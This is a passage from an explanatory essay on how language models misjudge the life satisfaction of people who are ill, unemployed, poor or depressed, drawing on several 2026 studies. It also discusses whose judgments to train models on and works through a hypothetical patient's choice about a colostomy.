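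All four models exaggerated how much less satisfied people were if they were unemployed or in poor health. Healthy people make a similar error about illness. The models' real exaggeration may be larger, because the survey itself probably overstates how much poor health lowers satisfaction. Gloomy people may rate both their health and their lives harshly. But the study did not report separate results for disabled people, many of whom consider themselves healthy. It also used older models, such as GPT-4o mini, so the results may not apply to current ones.

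The models made the opposite mistake with income, underestimating the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor people who were alike in other respects. But in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), Powdthavee tested six newer models on 93,901 people and found that these models slightly overestimated the difference. Satisfaction rose from the lowest of ten income groups to the highest by about 2.0 points in people's own answers and by 2.2 to 2.6 points in the models' estimates.

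These results don't necessarily conflict. The 2026 comparison did not adjust for poor people's worse health or higher unemployment, and the earlier models had exaggerated the effects of both. Neither study repeats the test that the women in Texas took. Those women knew little more than the income of the people they were judging, while a model given a full description of someone has less to infer.

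Powdthavee mainly studied how much people differ from each other. The standard deviation of life satisfaction within income groups averaged 2.17 points in people's own answers but 0.86 to 1.64 in the models' estimates, or 24 to 60 per cent less. The models did reproduce one broad pattern, that poor people's satisfaction varies more than rich people's.

Predictions can vary less than people's real answers without being wrong. If a description accounts for a quarter of the variance in people's satisfaction, the most accurate single estimates would have half the standard deviation of the real answers, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. These estimates become misleading when someone treats them as a simulated population and counts how many people in it are miserable. Most of the locked-in patients were fairly content, while a minority were close to despair. The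 best single estimate for them would be about +1 on their scale from −5 to +5, which describes few of them and hides those who are desperate.

When language models simulate many psychiatric patients, the patients can be too alike. Developers use simulated patients to train therapists and test other AI systems. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients played by 17 models with real people who had the same total scores on the same questionnaires. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On the PHQ-9, which asks how often someone has had each of nine symptoms of depression, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10 to 15 per cent of the questions, while simulated patients did so for at most 4.5 per cent. The simulated patients had almost every symptom, whereas real people with severe depression may still sleep well or have a normal appetite.

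The models also portrayed depression as more severe than their instructions specified. When they were told to play someone with mild depression (a score of 5 to 9 out of 27), their median score was 12. For moderate depression (10 to 14), it was 17. The models may have treated "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a score of at least 10. But two models that were told only that their problems had a mild effect on daily life still scored above the mild range at least 94 per cent of the time.

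| People judged | Direction of the models' error |
|---|---|
| People in poor health | Exaggerated how much less satisfied they were |
| Poor people, compared with richer people alike in other respects | Understated how much less satisfied they were |
| Poor people, without adjusting for other differences | Slightly exaggerated how much less satisfied they were |
| People with depression of a stated severity | Exaggerated how many symptoms they had, and usually the severity |

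So models don't make every hard life look worse than it is. The depression result is about symptoms rather than how someone would feel after a year of depression, so it doesn't show that models overestimate the misery of depression in general.

How a question is asked can change a model's answers too. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing small sums would feel. When they rated one outcome at a time, most models gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment had given the two about equally extreme ratings. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, the difference between gains and losses disappeared in one and slightly reversed in the other. The models rated money in the first person rather than predicting a patient's feelings, but someone who asks a model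 about an illness should still check whether asking the question differently changes the answer.

A more direct test would be to give a model the description of dialysis that Riis and colleagues used, ask how much of a typical week a patient spends in each mood, and compare the answer with patients' measured moods. Researchers would also need new measurements from patients with less well-known conditions, because a model may have learned the dialysis results from the published paper.

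### Whose judgments to learn from

Developers often train language models on human judgments. For example, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. If most of these people are healthy, the model may learn their mistakes about illness along with their values.

A system trained on outsiders' ratings learns their forecasting errors as if they were part of what people value. Training on insiders' ratings instead would not remove the problem, because the system would treat any recalibration of the rating scale as if insiders' lives were that much better. Nobody collects ratings that are free of both forecasting error and recalibration.

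Even without recalibration, an insider's high rating may come from new skills or from denial, and a system that learns from the rating alone can't distinguish the two. Ubel and colleagues concluded that insiders and outsiders both make errors, so it isn't safe for a system to copy either group's answers unchanged.

Collecting more judgments would not help either. If healthy people tend to make the same mistake, asking a million of them instead of a hundred will make the average more precise but leave the error about as large. Including some patients may also change the average very little. If one rater in a hundred were on dialysis, and patients and healthy people gave the average values that Sackett and Torrance found, the combined average would be 0.392, compared with 0.39 for healthy people alone.

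Tests can also hide the problem. The rule based on public surveys did as well as relatives because it predicted what people said they would choose. If developers test a system the same way, it will score better by copying a common forecasting error than by correcting it. It might even score lower for correctly predicting that a patient would be content, if the patient had expected to be miserable.

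Developers could reduce these errors by having a system learn forecasts from one kind of evidence and values from another. For forecasts, the system could use moods that patients recorded during their day, and surveys that followed people before and after they became ill. The Happier Lives Institute similarly advises researchers who compare the world's problems to use people's reports of their own lives instead of intuition. For values, the system could learn what people would give up to avoid a condition after seeing accurate evidence about it. But the experiments on informing the public suggest that people's answers would depend on how the evidence was presented, and someone would still have to decide whether the public's informed values or the patients' should count.

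The two kinds of training can lead to opposite mistakes. A model trained on healthy people's fears might discourage a patient from having a life-saving operation that would leave her disabled. One trained only on the reports of contented patients might lead someone to think a cure was hardly worth the trouble. A doctor who makes either mistake affects only her own patients, but a widely used model could mislead everyone who consults it.

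### A choice between a colostomy and bowel disease

Suppose Nadia has had severe inflammation of the lower bowel for eight years. She is often in pain and rarely goes anywhere without knowing where the nearest toilet is. Her surgeon offers her a permanent colostomy, which would probably relieve these symptoms. Although she knows what it is like to live with bowel disease, she is an outsider to life with a colostomy. She asks an adviser, who could be a nurse or a language model, whether to have the operation.

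The adviser might start with ratings of life with a colostomy. *Decision-making strategies* cites research by Boyd and colleagues in which people without a colostomy rated life with one at 0.80 on a scale from death (0) to perfect health (1), while people who had one rated it at 0.92. Suppose Nadia rates her present life at 0.85. Over the ten years after the operation, she would lose 0.5 quality-adjusted life years by the outsiders' rating but gain 0.7 by the patients' rating.

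Nadia has lived with her bowel disease for eight years, and her rating of 0.85 for her present life may reflect lower standards. Suppose that healthy people would rate that life at 0.75. They would then see the operation as an improvement from 0.75 to 0.80, and patients would see it as one from 0.85 to 0.92. Both groups would favour it, so the adviser would not have to choose between them. They seemed to disagree only because the adviser had compared a healthy person's rating of a colostomy with a patient's rating of bowel disease. Nadia's figures are invented, but a system that takes its ratings from many surveys could easily make this mistake.

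The adviser can tell Nadia that people without a colostomy often expect life with one to be worse than patients report. It should not promise quick improvement, though, because the new colostomy patients Peeters and colleagues studied improved less in the first month than they had expected. The adviser should also describe how much patients' experiences vary, and look for people whose disease and prospects resemble Nadia's. Someone who had a colostomy because of cancer may be comparing it with dying, while Nadia is comparing it with more years of bowel disease. She needs a forecast for those years too, because having lived with the disease doesn't tell her whether it will get worse.

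A language model should base these forecasts on studies of patients rather than on its general impression of illness, since models have overestimated how much poor health lowers satisfaction. It should also say when it has no good evidence about people like Nadia.

The adviser can separately report how insiders rate life with a colostomy. Current patients rate it highly, but the former patients whom Smith and colleagues surveyed rated it much lower. Nadia should hear both groups' ratings and be told that former patients may misremember how they felt. None of these ratings can show how much Nadia should mind having a colostomy.

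The adviser can question a claim by Nadia that she could never be happy with a colostomy, because it is a prediction and there is evidence about it. But if she says that she doesn't want her body to change in this way even if she would get used to it, a survey of contented patients can't show that she is wrong. She might also care about being able to take a long train journey without worrying. She has to decide how much surgical risk to accept, and how much weight to give to what she may want in five years.
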